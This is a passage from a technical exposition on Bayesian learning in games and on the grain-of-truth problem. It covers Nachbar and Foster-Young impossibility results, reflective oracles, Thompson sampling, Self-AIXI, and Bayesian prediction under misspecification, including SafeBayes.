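The remaining obstacle is that the players' beliefs must be specially chosen. For learnability and consistency both to hold, the players must rule out, before the first move, some strategies that are no stranger than the ones they allow. Nachbar describes this as building a kind of equilibrium assumption into the priors, even though learning was supposed to explain equilibrium.

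### Rational players who can't predict each other

Nachbar's theorem concerns which strategies a prior covers. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, instead change the game by making the players slightly uncertain about each other's payoffs. They place no restriction on the players' priors and don't even require the players to be Bayesian.

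In their example, the winner of matching pennies gets a prize that depends on the coins: an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips. Each player knows how much she likes each prize but not how much her opponent does. These values are drawn at random from a continuous range before the first round and never change.

Suppose both players care only about the current round, and that Ann gets 1.02 for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails, and 0 for a mismatch. She is indifferent between the two sides only if she forecasts that Ben will show heads with probability exactly 1/2.02, or 0.49504950… With any other forecast, however close, one side is better for her and she shows it with certainty.

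Ann's forecast depends on the moves so far and on her initial beliefs about Ben, but not on her taste in ice cream, which tells her nothing about him. There are only countably many finite histories, so her way of forecasting can produce only countably many numbers. The exact forecast she would need in order to randomise comes from a continuous range, so the probability that it matches one of those numbers is zero. The same is true of Ben, so with probability one neither of them ever randomises.

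But if both players show a side for certain in every round, they can't both forecast well. Ann shows the side she expects from Ben, and Ben shows the opposite of the side he expects from her. One of them loses each round, and the loser gave a probability of roughly one half or more to something that was certain not to happen. The loser's log loss for that round is therefore about 0.69 nats or more. A predictor has the same minimum loss against Putnam's opponent, even though Ann and Ben are only trying to win a coin game, not to defeat a predictor.

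James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who look only one round ahead. Foster and Young extend it to patient players, who might cooperate tacitly or punish each other. If both players forecast well over a long enough stretch, they roughly agree about the payoffs to come. Since one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, and either can break even by flipping a fair coin, neither can expect to gain much. Neither can therefore be nearly certain to show one particular side, because the other would foresee it and win more than this small amount in a single round. So both must randomise round after round. A player will do this only if she is indifferent between showing heads throughout the stretch and showing tails throughout. Foster and Young show that if all but one of her payoffs are fixed, at most one value of the remaining payoff makes her indifferent. The probability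 of drawing that value is again zero.

The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives each move a positive probability, and it applies small random changes to their payoffs. For almost all such changes, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never comes close to equilibrium. Learning to predict requires only that the average squared error of the forecasts go to zero, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed.

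If the players forecast from past frequencies, the shares of heads and tails approach those of the equilibrium. Play then looks random to someone who sees only the totals, even though the players' forecasts about each other are failing.

The result depends on the payoffs coming from a continuous range. *Belief Learning* notes that if the actual payoffs had positive probability from the start, learning would work as Kalai and Lehrer describe, and in ordinary matching pennies both players would end up flipping fair coins. With a continuous range, the players can only learn each other's tastes approximately. An approximate estimate is enough to predict a coin, because a bias close to the true one gives nearly the same predictions. But a player with nearly the same tastes as Ben may do the opposite of what Ben does, so learning Ben's tastes more and more precisely is never enough to predict his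 next move.

The argument also depends on exact optimisation. It no longer applies if a player accepts a nearly optimal payoff, because that player can flip a coin whenever the two sides are nearly equal in value. Nachbar's result is the better guide to real systems because it still holds under small departures from the optimum. Researchers in AI safety theory cite both results. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses them to argue that the grain-of-truth requirement is very strict, and to motivate agents whose hypotheses describe only part of their environment.

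### A mixture outside its own class

A predictor that makes no moves faces the same obstacle if something in its environment responds to its forecasts. In Putnam's proof, the opponent does the opposite of what the predictor forecasts, and no Bayes mixture can give positive weight to the opponent constructed against it.

Suppose a class of predictors contains the opponent of each of its members, and a Bayes mixture gives positive weight to everything in the class. If the mixture were itself a member, its opponent would be a member too and would have positive weight, which is impossible. So the mixture can't belong to the class.

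The class of all computable predictors also contains the opponents that defeat them, since a program can run a predictor and reverse its forecast. A mixture over the whole class is therefore not computable. The argument is much the same when computing time is limited. If the class consists of all predictors whose running time is polynomial in the length of the history, it still contains their opponents, so the mixture over it must take longer than polynomial time. Nachbar credits the general observation to the statistician Philip Dawid, who noted in 1985 that a Bayesian who considers a suitably broad set of processes will forecast by a rule more complicated than any process in the set.

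Solomonoff's M isn't computable, but it belongs to the wider class of predictors that programs can approximate from below. That class avoids the contradiction because it doesn't contain every opponent. An opponent that does the opposite of a forecast has to know which symbol has the higher probability, and lower bounds that may still rise don't always show which one does. An agent that uses M to choose its actions has the same difficulty, because it has to compare the values of its options.

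Suppose Ann and Ben repeatedly play matching pennies, and Ann wins a round when their coins show the same side. Her prior gives weight to every computable strategy, and she always shows the side she thinks Ben is more likely to show. If a program could compute her moves, another could compute the opposite moves, and Ann would lose every round if Ben used it. But her prior would give his strategy positive weight, so her forecasts could favour the wrong side only a limited number of times, and after that she would win every round. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute Ann's moves. If Ben also gives weight to every computable strategy and plays his best response, no program can compute his moves either. Each agent's prior then covers every computable strategy but omits the strategy the other agent is using.

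An environment that contains a predictor of this kind may still be in the predictor's hypothesis class if nobody acts on the forecasts, because the predictor then has no effect on what it observes. Once somebody acts on a forecast, the environment's next step depends on that forecast, which no hypothesis in the class can compute.

### Each player simulates the other

Suppose Ann and Ben are computer programs instead, and each can read the other's code. The obvious way for Ann to predict Ben is to run his program. But if his program also runs hers, Ann simulates Ben simulating Ann, and so on forever, so neither reaches an answer. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to guess which of two cups Westley has poisoned by working out what Westley expects him to think.

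Real programs have limited time, so their simulations have to stop at some depth. Suppose that at depth 0 both programs show heads, and that at any greater depth each simulates the other at one level less and plays the best reply. When both run at the same depth, the results are as follows.

| Depth of both programs | Ann shows | Ben shows | Who predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | tails | Ben |
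| 2 | tails | tails | Ann |
| 3 | tails | heads | Ben |
| 4 | heads | heads | Ann |

When Ann and Ben predict each other, at least one of them is wrong whatever depth they run to, and giving both more computing power only changes who is wrong. Ann can be sure of predicting Ben correctly if she runs exactly one level deeper than he does, but then he can't also run one level deeper than she does. If they run to the same depth, each perfectly models an opponent slightly simpler than the one actually playing.

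Game theorists usually end the regress by assuming that the players are in a Nash equilibrium from the start. Wyeth and colleagues object that a Bayesian has no reason to arrive at any particular equilibrium. If Ben has mostly shown heads in the past, a Bayesian in Ann's position would show heads, whatever the equilibrium prescribes. They instead keep the players Bayesian and give them all access to the same reflective oracle, so Ann can ask it how likely Ben is to show heads instead of running his program.

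## Reflective oracles and classes that contain their own best predictors

Ann and Ben can rely on the oracle only if it correctly answers questions about programs whose behaviour depends on the oracle's answers. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano defined such oracles in 2015 and proved that they exist. The definition avoids contradictions by letting the oracle answer some questions at random.

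### What a reflective oracle answers

A query has three parts: a program, an input for that program, and a threshold p between 0 and 1. The program prints 0 or 1. It may flip coins, and it may query the same oracle. The query asks whether the program prints 1 with a probability above p, and two rules constrain the answer:

- If the program prints 1 with a probability greater than p, the answer must be yes.
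- If the program prints 0 with a probability greater than 1 − p, the answer must be no.

When neither rule applies, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed probability of yes. This happens when the threshold exactly equals the program's probability of printing 1. It can also happen when the program sometimes runs forever without printing anything, such as a program that prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never stops.

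| Threshold | Answer |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes |
| From 0.5 to 0.7 | Neither rule applies |
| Above 0.7 | No |

The original definition, which Wyeth and colleagues also use, adds that the answers must switch from yes to no at a single cutoff, here somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7. The answer may be random only at the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.6, the oracle in effect treats the program as printing 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, which splits the missing 0.2 equally between the two outputs. Anyone with access to the oracle can find the cutoff by repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds, and ten queries locate it to within a thousandth. Every program therefore gets a complete set of probabilities, including programs that sometimes never stop.

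### A program that does the opposite

The hardest case for such an oracle is a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Leike and colleagues describe a program that queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to print 1 than 0, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. (A standard construction lets a program obtain its own code for such a query.) Any definite answer is therefore wrong.

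Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The program then prints 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were more than 1/2, the program would print 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer no, and q would be 0. If q were less than 1/2, the program would print 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes, and q would be 1. So q must be 1/2, in which case the program prints 1 exactly half the time, neither rule applies, and the oracle may answer at random.

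The random answers also limit what programs can learn from the oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use reflective oracles to decide reliably whether an arbitrary program ever stops, so a reflective oracle can't replace the oracles that Turing studied.

### Why one exists, and how a search finds it

The existence proof uses tables that list, for every query, the probability of a yes and, for every program, the probability that it prints 1. Most such tables are inconsistent, but the proof shows that at least one is consistent with itself. Revising a table means changing each answer to whatever the listed output probabilities require and recalculating each output probability one computing step ahead, using the listed answers whenever a program queries the oracle. A table that a revision can leave unchanged is self-consistent and describes a reflective oracle.

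A graph can show this for the contrary program, with the program's probability of printing 1 on the horizontal axis and the required probability of a yes on the vertical axis. The requirement is a step, with a value of 0 to the left of one half, 1 to the right, and anything from 0 to 1 exactly at one half. The program's behaviour is a straight line sloping down from one corner to the other, and it crosses the vertical part of the step at its midpoint. If the oracle had to give one definite answer at one half, the step would have a gap there, and the line could pass through without touching it.

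Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this picture to many dimensions, and Ky Fan extended it to infinitely many in 1952. The theorem guarantees that some table is one of its own permitted revisions, as long as each table's permitted revisions form a convex set and don't jump as the table changes. Game theorists use the same theorem to prove that games have Nash equilibria.

However, the theorem gives no way to find the table. Leike and colleagues supplied one by showing that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge on each of the oracle's answers. There may be no way to tell when a guess is close. For example, whether a given program ever stops is limit-computable. One can run the program, guess "never" while it runs, and change the guess if it stops. The guess changes at most once, but someone who sees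 "never" can't tell whether it is final.

Their search for a reflective oracle works through an ordered list of all possible queries:

1. At level k, propose a probability of yes for each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k).
2. Run the programs in those queries for k steps, using the proposed answers, and add up the probabilities of what they print. Reject the proposal if it breaks either rule.
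3. If the proposal passes, extend it to level k + 1, where the earlier entries may change only slightly. If no extension passes, go back a level and try another proposal.

Each check takes finite time, and each level has finitely many proposals. Since a reflective oracle exists, rounding its answers gives an endless chain of proposals that all pass, so the search can't run out of proposals. It returns to any given level only finitely many times, so every entry eventually stops changing. But a proposal can pass at one level and turn out to have no valid extension at a much later one. The number of proposals also grows very quickly, reaching about 10^30 for the first ten queries alone.

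### A class that contains its own mixture

Suppose the hypothesis class consists of all programs with access to one particular reflective oracle, which fills in any missing probabilities. The class contains every environment whose probabilities an ordinary program can compute, because a program with access to the oracle need not use it. Leike and colleagues prove that the class also contains the Bayes mixture over itself. A program can compute this mixture by querying the oracle for each hypothesis's forecasts, multiplying them by the weights and adding up the results. That program has access to the oracle, so it is also in the class.

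The class of ordinary programs couldn't contain its own mixture because of the opponent that does the opposite of each forecast. The new class also contains such an opponent, which queries the oracle on whether the mixture gives 1 a probability above one half, then prints 0 if so and 1 if not. But this opponent has some positive weight w in the mixture, so the total expected divergence can't exceed ln(1/w). Whenever the forecast differs from one half, the opponent's next symbol is certain and the mixture has given it a probability below one half, which adds a divergence of at least 0.69 nats. If w is 1/1000, the expected number of such days is at most ten. On every other day, the mixture gives both symbols a probability of exactly one half, so the opponent can't print the less likely one.

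Good predictions are only half of what the class needs, because it must also contain the best responses to them. Suppose Ann has to choose between heads and tails. With the oracle's help she can calculate the value of each option as precisely as she likes, but if the two values are equal, no amount of precision will ever confirm it. Leike and colleagues get round this with a program that prints 1 with probability

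1/2 + (value of heads − value of tails)/2,

where the values lie between 0 and 1. Ann asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. If heads is better, the answer must be yes, and if tails is better, it must be no. If they are equally good, the answer may be random, but then either choice is a best response. One query is enough, and Ann's strategy is itself a program with access to the oracle.

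The class therefore contains any environment made up of a computable game and other Bayesian agents whose priors range over the same class. Solving the grain-of-truth problem requires this closure, which lets each agent give positive weight to agents as powerful as itself.

Reflective oracles also explain why anyone would randomise. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, both players show heads half the time, although each is indifferent between heads and tails and so has no reason to prefer that frequency. Suppose Ann, who wins if the pennies match, and Ben, who wins if they don't, know each other's programs, and each shows the side that the oracle indicates. If Ann showed heads more than half the time, Ben would always show tails, so Ann would always show tails too, which contradicts the assumption. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players show each side half the time.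 Leike and colleagues prove that mutual best responses of this kind exist in every game that a program with access to the oracle can compute.

The same freedom is part of Wyeth and colleagues' reply to Foster and Young, whose players almost never reach the exact forecast that would leave them indifferent. The mixture includes programs that sometimes run forever. By filling in their missing probabilities, the oracle can move a player's forecast to exactly the point of indifference. Foster and Young's conclusion still holds for payoffs drawn from a continuous range, because programs in the class can compute almost none of the real numbers.

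### What Wyeth and colleagues corrected

The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately to its agents. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its authors, found this claim incomplete because the paper hadn't constructed the class of strategies that the theorem needs or proved that the theorem's conditions held. The paper also said that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which the theorem doesn't require.

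The later paper distinguishes a weak grain-of-truth property (absolute continuity) from a strong one (positive weight). Under either version, the property must hold whatever strategies from the class the other players use, and each player's best response must belong to the class. The weak version is enough when the players know the game and are uncertain only about each other. For unknown games, the paper uses a form of the strong version.

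To satisfy the weak version, Wyeth and colleagues needed a mixture over strategies that is itself a strategy in the class. This is difficult with Solomonoff-style weights, which add up to less than one and which programs can approximate only from below. Computing forecasts of the next move from the mixture's probabilities for whole histories requires dividing by a quantity that can also be approximated only from below, and approximating the divisor from below doesn't approximate the quotient from below. Their solution is a program that queries the oracle about itself and uses its own past forecasts, with any missing probability already filled in, as the divisor. For each strategy in the class, the resulting strategy gives every history at least that strategy's weight times the probability that strategy gives it, so it has the dominance property of a Bayes mixture.

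If all players use this mixture as their belief about each opponent and play best responses, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies in any repeated game with computable payoffs. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up showing heads about half the time. A deterministic best response always exists but typically lies outside the class, as it did for the players who modelled each other as biased coins. However, this class also contains a randomised best response.

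Wyeth and colleagues also apply the class to agents that are uncertain about their own future behaviour. Hutter's AIXI, the usual idealised agent in this field, combines Solomonoff's prediction method with planning over an unlimited future. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. It chooses the next action that would be best if it then behaved as predicted. For those predictions to become accurate, the agent's own strategy has to be among those it considers possible. Catt and colleagues assumed this without constructing a class for which it is true. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies with access to a reflective oracle form such a class.

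### Good predictions and bad choices

Convergence to equilibrium in these results depends on the players knowing the game. Leike and colleagues use a version of matching pennies to show what can go wrong otherwise. Neither player knows the rules or even that another player exists. Each chooses heads or tails in every round and sees only a reward of 1 or 0. One player, Ann, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while the other, Ben, always chooses heads.

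| Round | Ann shows | Ben shows | Ann's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | heads | heads | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | tails | heads | 0 | 1 |
| Average, repeated forever | | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Both could do much better. Ann would win every round by always showing heads, and Ben would by repeating tails, tails, heads. But under some priors neither ever switches, even though both priors give positive weight to the true environment.

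Leike and colleagues call such priors dogmatic. Suppose Ben gives 90 per cent probability to an environment that behaves exactly like the true one as long as he shows heads, but pays him nothing ever again once he shows tails. If he is patient, continuing to show heads is worth about 1/3 per round, while trying tails is worth at most 0.1, because he has only a 10 per cent chance of ever being paid again. He therefore keeps showing heads, and because both hypotheses predict the same observations when he does, the 90 per cent never falls. Any weight above 2/3 on this hypothesis stops Ben from experimenting. Ann earns more from her present strategy, so a weight of only a little over 1/3 on a similar hypothesis is enough to stop her.

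Ben accurately predicts what he sees and is wrong only about an action he never takes. A prior like his is contrived, but the class includes such environments, and the grain-of-truth condition doesn't limit how much weight the prior gives them. Leike and colleagues conclude that no meaningful convergence result is possible for Bayesian agents in unknown games without further assumptions about the agents' priors.

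Their remedy is Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were certainly true, rather than choosing the action that is best on average over all hypotheses. Then it draws again. Each stretch has to be long enough for a plan to produce results. If each round counts nine tenths as much as the one before, half of all future value lies in the next seven rounds and 99 per cent in the next 44. The stretches grow longer over time to cover an ever larger share of future value.

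In the example, Ben would draw the true environment about one time in ten. He would then show tails and receive a reward, which would reduce the weight of the dogmatic hypothesis to zero. As long as the true environment keeps some weight, the agent will sometimes act as if it were in that environment and collect the evidence that a dogmatic prior would have kept it from collecting. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player uses Thompson sampling over the oracle class, then in any computable game, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches one. The players needn't know the rules or how many others are playing.

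But Thompson sampling doesn't distinguish dangerous experiments from useful ones. If showing tails really had ended Ben's rewards permanently, he would still have tried it sooner or later. He would then meet the theorem's standard of optimal play from that point on, because the standard compares an agent with the best that is still possible after what has already happened. The theorem is therefore a poor guarantee when some mistakes are irreversible. The Bayesian agent avoids such experiments, so it may never find out that a feared action is harmless.

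### Agents that also predict themselves

Both AIXI and the agents in the 2016 paper treat the agent as separate from its environment. Self-AIXI predicts its own actions but keeps those predictions apart from its model of the environment. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by having each hypothesis describe a whole universe, including the agent. A single mixture then predicts both the agent's observations and its actions.

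The agent's own choices then become evidence about everything else. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, suppose an agent faces a copy of itself and believes the copy will make the same choice with probability c. It expects 3c from cooperating and c + 5(1 − c), or 5 − 4c, from defecting, so cooperation looks better whenever c is above 5/7, about 71 per cent. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it indicates about the world. Under causal decision theory, only the action's effects count, so the agent should defect, because its choice to cooperate doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential approach, partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because it suits current AI models, which estimate what usually accompanies an action rather than what intervening would change.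 They also argue that a preference for short programs leads agents to expect others like themselves, because a universe with two copies of the same agent has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

For such agents, the grain-of-truth problem is to find a class of universes that includes universes containing the agents themselves. Meulemans and colleagues solve it in two ways. The first extends the reflective-oracle construction to whole universes. The second introduces the reflective universal inductor, whose oracle answers questions only about the forecasts of a mixture over all programs that can query that oracle. The mixture therefore makes predictions about agents that use it to predict. They prove that a consistent version exists, but don't know whether it is unique for a given prior.

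| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query concerns | What any chosen program will print | What the shared mixture forecasts |
| Programs that never stop | The oracle fills in the missing probability | The missing probability stays out of the mixture |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Planning | Unlimited horizon | Finite horizon, which can grow over time |

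The restriction on planning exists because, before printing each symbol, a program must set a limit on how many queries it will make. An agent can therefore only approximate the value of its options, and only up to a finite horizon. The convergence result still holds if the horizon keeps growing and the errors keep shrinking.

That result is weaker than Kalai and Lehrer's. Each agent ends up responding almost optimally to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens is likely to contradict those beliefs, but the agents can still be wrong about what would follow from actions that none of them takes. The growing horizons matter, because a separate theorem shows that an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead may never learn to act optimally even by its own beliefs, despite a grain of truth. The counterexample adapts the idea of a dogmatic prior by measuring program length in an unfortunately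 chosen programming language. It covers Self-AIXI, which plans one step ahead, and refutes Catt and colleagues' conjecture that reasonable hypothesis classes would avoid the problem.

### What the solution assumes

All of these results require every agent to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say this assumption is hard to justify for players in general. It is more natural for one agent predicting itself, which needs to be consistent only with itself. More speculatively, they suggest it could describe members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. An agent with a private oracle can still learn to predict any computable environment. But an opponent with a different oracle may behave in ways that no program using the agent's own oracle can reproduce, so the agent's class may not contain that opponent.

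Sharing an oracle is a strong assumption because there are many reflective oracles, and they disagree. In the bank example, publishing a probability p of a run made the true probability f(p), and 10, 60 and 90 per cent were all self-confirming. Suppose a program uses the oracle to find its own probability p of printing "run", and then prints "run" with probability f(p). A reflective oracle can give any of the three values for this program. A construction by Wyeth and colleagues extends each choice to a complete reflective oracle, which also answers every other query consistently. If a forecaster consulted an oracle that gives 10 per cent while the depositors' program used one that gives 90, the forecast would be wrong by 80 percentage points, even though both oracles are reflective.

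The shared oracle thus partly replaces the equilibrium assumption that game theorists usually make. The players still learn each other's strategies from experience, and their priors are far broader than a single equilibrium. But they don't have to agree on how to resolve their mutual predictions, because the oracle settles this before the first move. The definition requires only that the oracle's answers be consistent, so it doesn't favour a safe bank over a failed one. In the search that Leike and colleagues describe, the outcome can depend on the order in which the program happens to list queries and try answers.

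Every reflective oracle's class contains the computable environments, but the choice of oracle affects which others it contains. If a program never prints anything, the rules allow the oracle to give it any probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues point out that for any environment, including those no ordinary program can compute, some reflective oracle would put it in the class. Some reflective oracles aren't limit-computable.

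No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, the contrary program would calculate the oracle's answer to its own question instead of querying the oracle, and then reliably do the opposite. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical but hope that its limit-computability will lead to practical methods. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that reflective oracles may roughly model how people with limited computing power stop reasoning about each other's reasoning. But a real system has to stop the search at some level and act on the answers it has by then. This makes its forecasts computable, so Putnam's argument applies to them again.

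## How a Bayesian predictor behaves when every hypothesis is false

Every computable predictor predicts some environments badly, so a real predictor may well face an environment outside its hypothesis class, which statisticians call misspecification. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the problem, because the weights still sum to one and any weight that one false hypothesis loses goes to other false hypotheses.

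### The closest hypothesis wins

Suppose a coin lands heads 55 per cent of the time, and a predictor considers only the hypotheses that the probability of heads is 1/4 or 3/4. Each head triples the odds in favour of 3/4, and each tail divides them by three, so every flip moves the log odds by ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Because heads are slightly more common, the log odds shift in favour of 3/4 by 0.11 nats a flip on average. After 1,000 flips, the weight on 1/4 is typically around 10^(−48). The predictor is then practically certain that heads has a probability of 75 per cent, and further flips will not bring its forecast down to 55 per cent.

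The same calculation works for any two hypotheses ν₁ and ν₂ when the observations are independent. By the law of large numbers, the average movement per observation in the log-odds of ν₁ against ν₂ approaches

D(μ‖ν₂) − D(μ‖ν₁),

where μ is the true environment and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the coin, this is 0.204 − 0.094 = 0.110 nats. The hypothesis with the larger divergence loses its weight exponentially fast.

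*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proves the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually puts all its weight on the hypotheses closest to the truth in this sense. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to classes that no finite list of parameters can describe. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives conditions under which the posterior still converges when the observations depend on each other in complicated ways.

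Although a badly chosen prior matters less as data come in, Jewson (2026) notes in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a badly chosen hypothesis class usually goes on doing damage. The predictor's stated uncertainty can also be wrong even when its central estimate is right. Suppose it estimates a bus's average delay assuming that delays have a standard deviation of one minute, when the real figure is two. Its estimate approaches the true average, but its 95 per cent credible interval contains that average only about 67 per cent of the time, however many buses it has seen.

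Misspecification also makes the posterior slower to settle. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a predictor with two hypotheses, that heads has probability 0.2 and that it has probability 0.8. If the true probability is 0.8, the chance that the predictor favours 0.2 after 50 flips is about 2 in 100,000. If the true probability is 0.6, the chance is about 1 in 10, although 0.8 is still the better hypothesis.

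### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

If the coin is fair, the hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4 are equally far from the truth and the drift disappears. The log-odds still move by 1.10 nats a flip, but up and down with equal probability. After 10,000 flips, the number of heads typically differs from the number of tails by about 100, so the log-odds favour one hypothesis by about 110 nats. In about 96 per cent of such runs, the predictor gives one hypothesis a weight above 99 per cent, and chance determines which one.

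The predictor never settles on one hypothesis, because a random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often. The hypothesis it favours changes about 40 times on average in the first 10,000 flips and about 400 times in the first million. Between changes, it mostly forecasts heads with a probability near 75 or 25 per cent, and its log loss is about 0.14 nats a flip higher than that of somebody who knows the coin is fair. Updating on the flips makes its forecasts worse than the one it started with, which was exactly one half because the two hypotheses had equal weight.

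Philosophers and statisticians call this case the fair-balance paradox. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* argues that it reveals an unattractive feature of the Bayesian approach to scientific inference. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, Yang conjectured in 2007 that the same effect explains why Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees are often overconfident.

Exact ties are unusual, but near ties behave the same way for a long time. If heads has a probability of 50.5 per cent, the drift towards 3/4 takes about 10,000 flips to become as large as the typical random movement. Until then, the predictor can easily be almost certain of the worse hypothesis.

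Adding the hypothesis 1/2, or every rate between 1/4 and 3/4, would fix the problem. Filling the gaps between hypotheses is much harder in more complex settings.

### When simple data lead to complicated models

Grünwald and van Ommen show this with linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. Their predictor forecasts a number from up to 50 measured quantities. Under each hypothesis, the number is a weighted sum of some of these quantities plus random noise that is equally variable everywhere. Only the first four quantities actually matter, each with a weight of 0.1.

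They generate data in two ways. In one experiment, the noise has a variance of 1/40 at every point, so the class contains the truth. In the other, a fair coin decides whether each point is easy or noisy. At an easy point, all the quantities and the outcome are zero. At a noisy point, the variance is 1/20, so the average variance is again 1/40. In both experiments, the best hypothesis in the class has the four correct coefficients and a variance of 1/40. In the second experiment, it is false only because it gives every point the same variance.

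The easy points lie exactly on the relationship that the predictor should learn, but they make its forecasts much worse. Its posterior shifts to models with many irrelevant quantities. Over roughly the first 100 data points, its average squared error is about three times that of the best hypothesis, and it underestimates its own errors. Raising the number of candidate quantities from 50 to 100 greatly delays its recovery, whereas with the correct class it performs excellently and the same change makes almost no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with the wrong class and unlimited candidates it might never recover, though they don't prove this for regression. Grünwald and Langford proved a similar result in 2007 for a more artificial problem.

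This happens because the predictor scores its hypotheses by log loss. At the easy points, a mixture of complicated models correctly gives a very narrow forecast around zero, so its log loss there is very low. Its forecasts elsewhere are wrong, but they add less log loss than the mixture saves at the easy points. In one run, the mixture's total log loss stayed below that of the best single hypothesis until about the hundredth data point. At around the ninetieth, the mixture's lead was so large that its own prior gave a lead of that size a probability below e^(−30), or about 1 in 10 trillion.

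A mixture of regression models can have a low log loss even if every model in it gives poor estimates, because an average of several regression models isn't itself a regression model of the same kind. To exclude the problem, the class would have to include every such average, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical for regression.

Their remedy is to update more slowly. Instead of multiplying a hypothesis's weight by its probability for the data, they multiply it by that probability raised to a power η between 0 and 1:

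w(ν | x, η) ∝ w(ν) ν(x)^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the predictor learns nothing. The paper's method, SafeBayes, tries values of η from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it adds up the predictor's expected log loss if it made each forecast with a single hypothesis, drawn afresh from its posterior. It picks the value with the lowest total. Averaging the hypotheses' forecasts doesn't improve this score, so the predictor can do well only by putting its weight on hypotheses that are good individually. In a simpler version of the experiment, with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4.

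SafeBayes needs about twice as much data to reach a given accuracy with the wrong class as with the correct one. Grünwald and van Ommen expected this because half the points are identical and provide little information. With the correct class, SafeBayes does slightly worse than ordinary updating in this experiment. In a related experiment, they chose η by a standard Bayesian method, which failed badly.

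They call their data "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this. When they gave the easy points a little variation, the effect was smaller but persisted. Slower updating doesn't always fix the problem either. For the fair coin, any fixed η only shrinks each step. With η = 0.1, the predictor still typically favors a false hypothesis by about 11 nats after 10,000 flips.

### A bound that doesn't need the truth

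The regression predictor's low log loss follows from a theorem that holds for every Bayes mixture. Its proof starts from dominance, which holds for every hypothesis in the class, true or false:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) ν(x).

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln ν(x) + ln(1/w(ν)).

The left-hand side is the predictor's total log loss, and −ln ν(x) is the total log loss of the hypothesis. The predictor's regret, the difference between its total loss and that of the best hypothesis, is therefore at most ln(1/w), where w is the best hypothesis's prior weight. The proof does not depend on how the sequence was generated, so the bound holds even if the environment is uncomputable, contains other learners, or responds to the predictor's forecasts.

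The main reply to worries about misspecification is that a Bayesian predictor can do nearly as well as its best hypothesis even when every hypothesis is false. *Embedded Agency* describes each hypothesis as an adviser and its weight as how much the predictor trusts it. In this account, the predictor comes to copy a better adviser before it has lost much by not doing so earlier. On this reading, a predictor that uses Solomonoff's mixture only has to do nearly as well as any forecasting method that a program can carry out, so it needn't assume that the world is a computer program.

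Jewson reviews a related justification. Suppose someone who doesn't believe any of the hypotheses wants to choose weights q that fit the data without straying too far from the prior. One reasonable way is to minimise

Σ q(ν) (−ln ν(x)) + D(q‖w).

The ordinary Bayesian posterior attains the minimum, which is −ln ξ(x), the mixture's total log loss. Putting all of q on a single hypothesis gives the right-hand side of the regret bound, which therefore can't be below the minimum. Bayes' rule is thus a sensible way to balance fit against prior opinion even when nobody thinks the class contains the truth.

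The bound also shows that enlarging the class adds little to the predictor's loss. A new hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million raises the total loss by at most a millionth of a nat or so, and if it turns out to be the best, the regret is at most 13.8 nats. The commuter could add the alternating bus pattern and thousands of others, each with a weight this small.

But the bound compares the predictor only with its own hypotheses. In the fair-coin example, its total loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than 0.69 nats, yet after 10,000 flips it has typically lost around 1,400 nats more than someone who knew the coin was fair. Against Putnam's opponent, which always produces the symbol the predictor rated less likely, the predictor loses at least 0.69 nats per symbol. The bound still holds, so every hypothesis in the class must do almost as badly. After 100 symbols,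 for example, a hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/1000 must have lost at least 62 nats.

### What low regret leaves open

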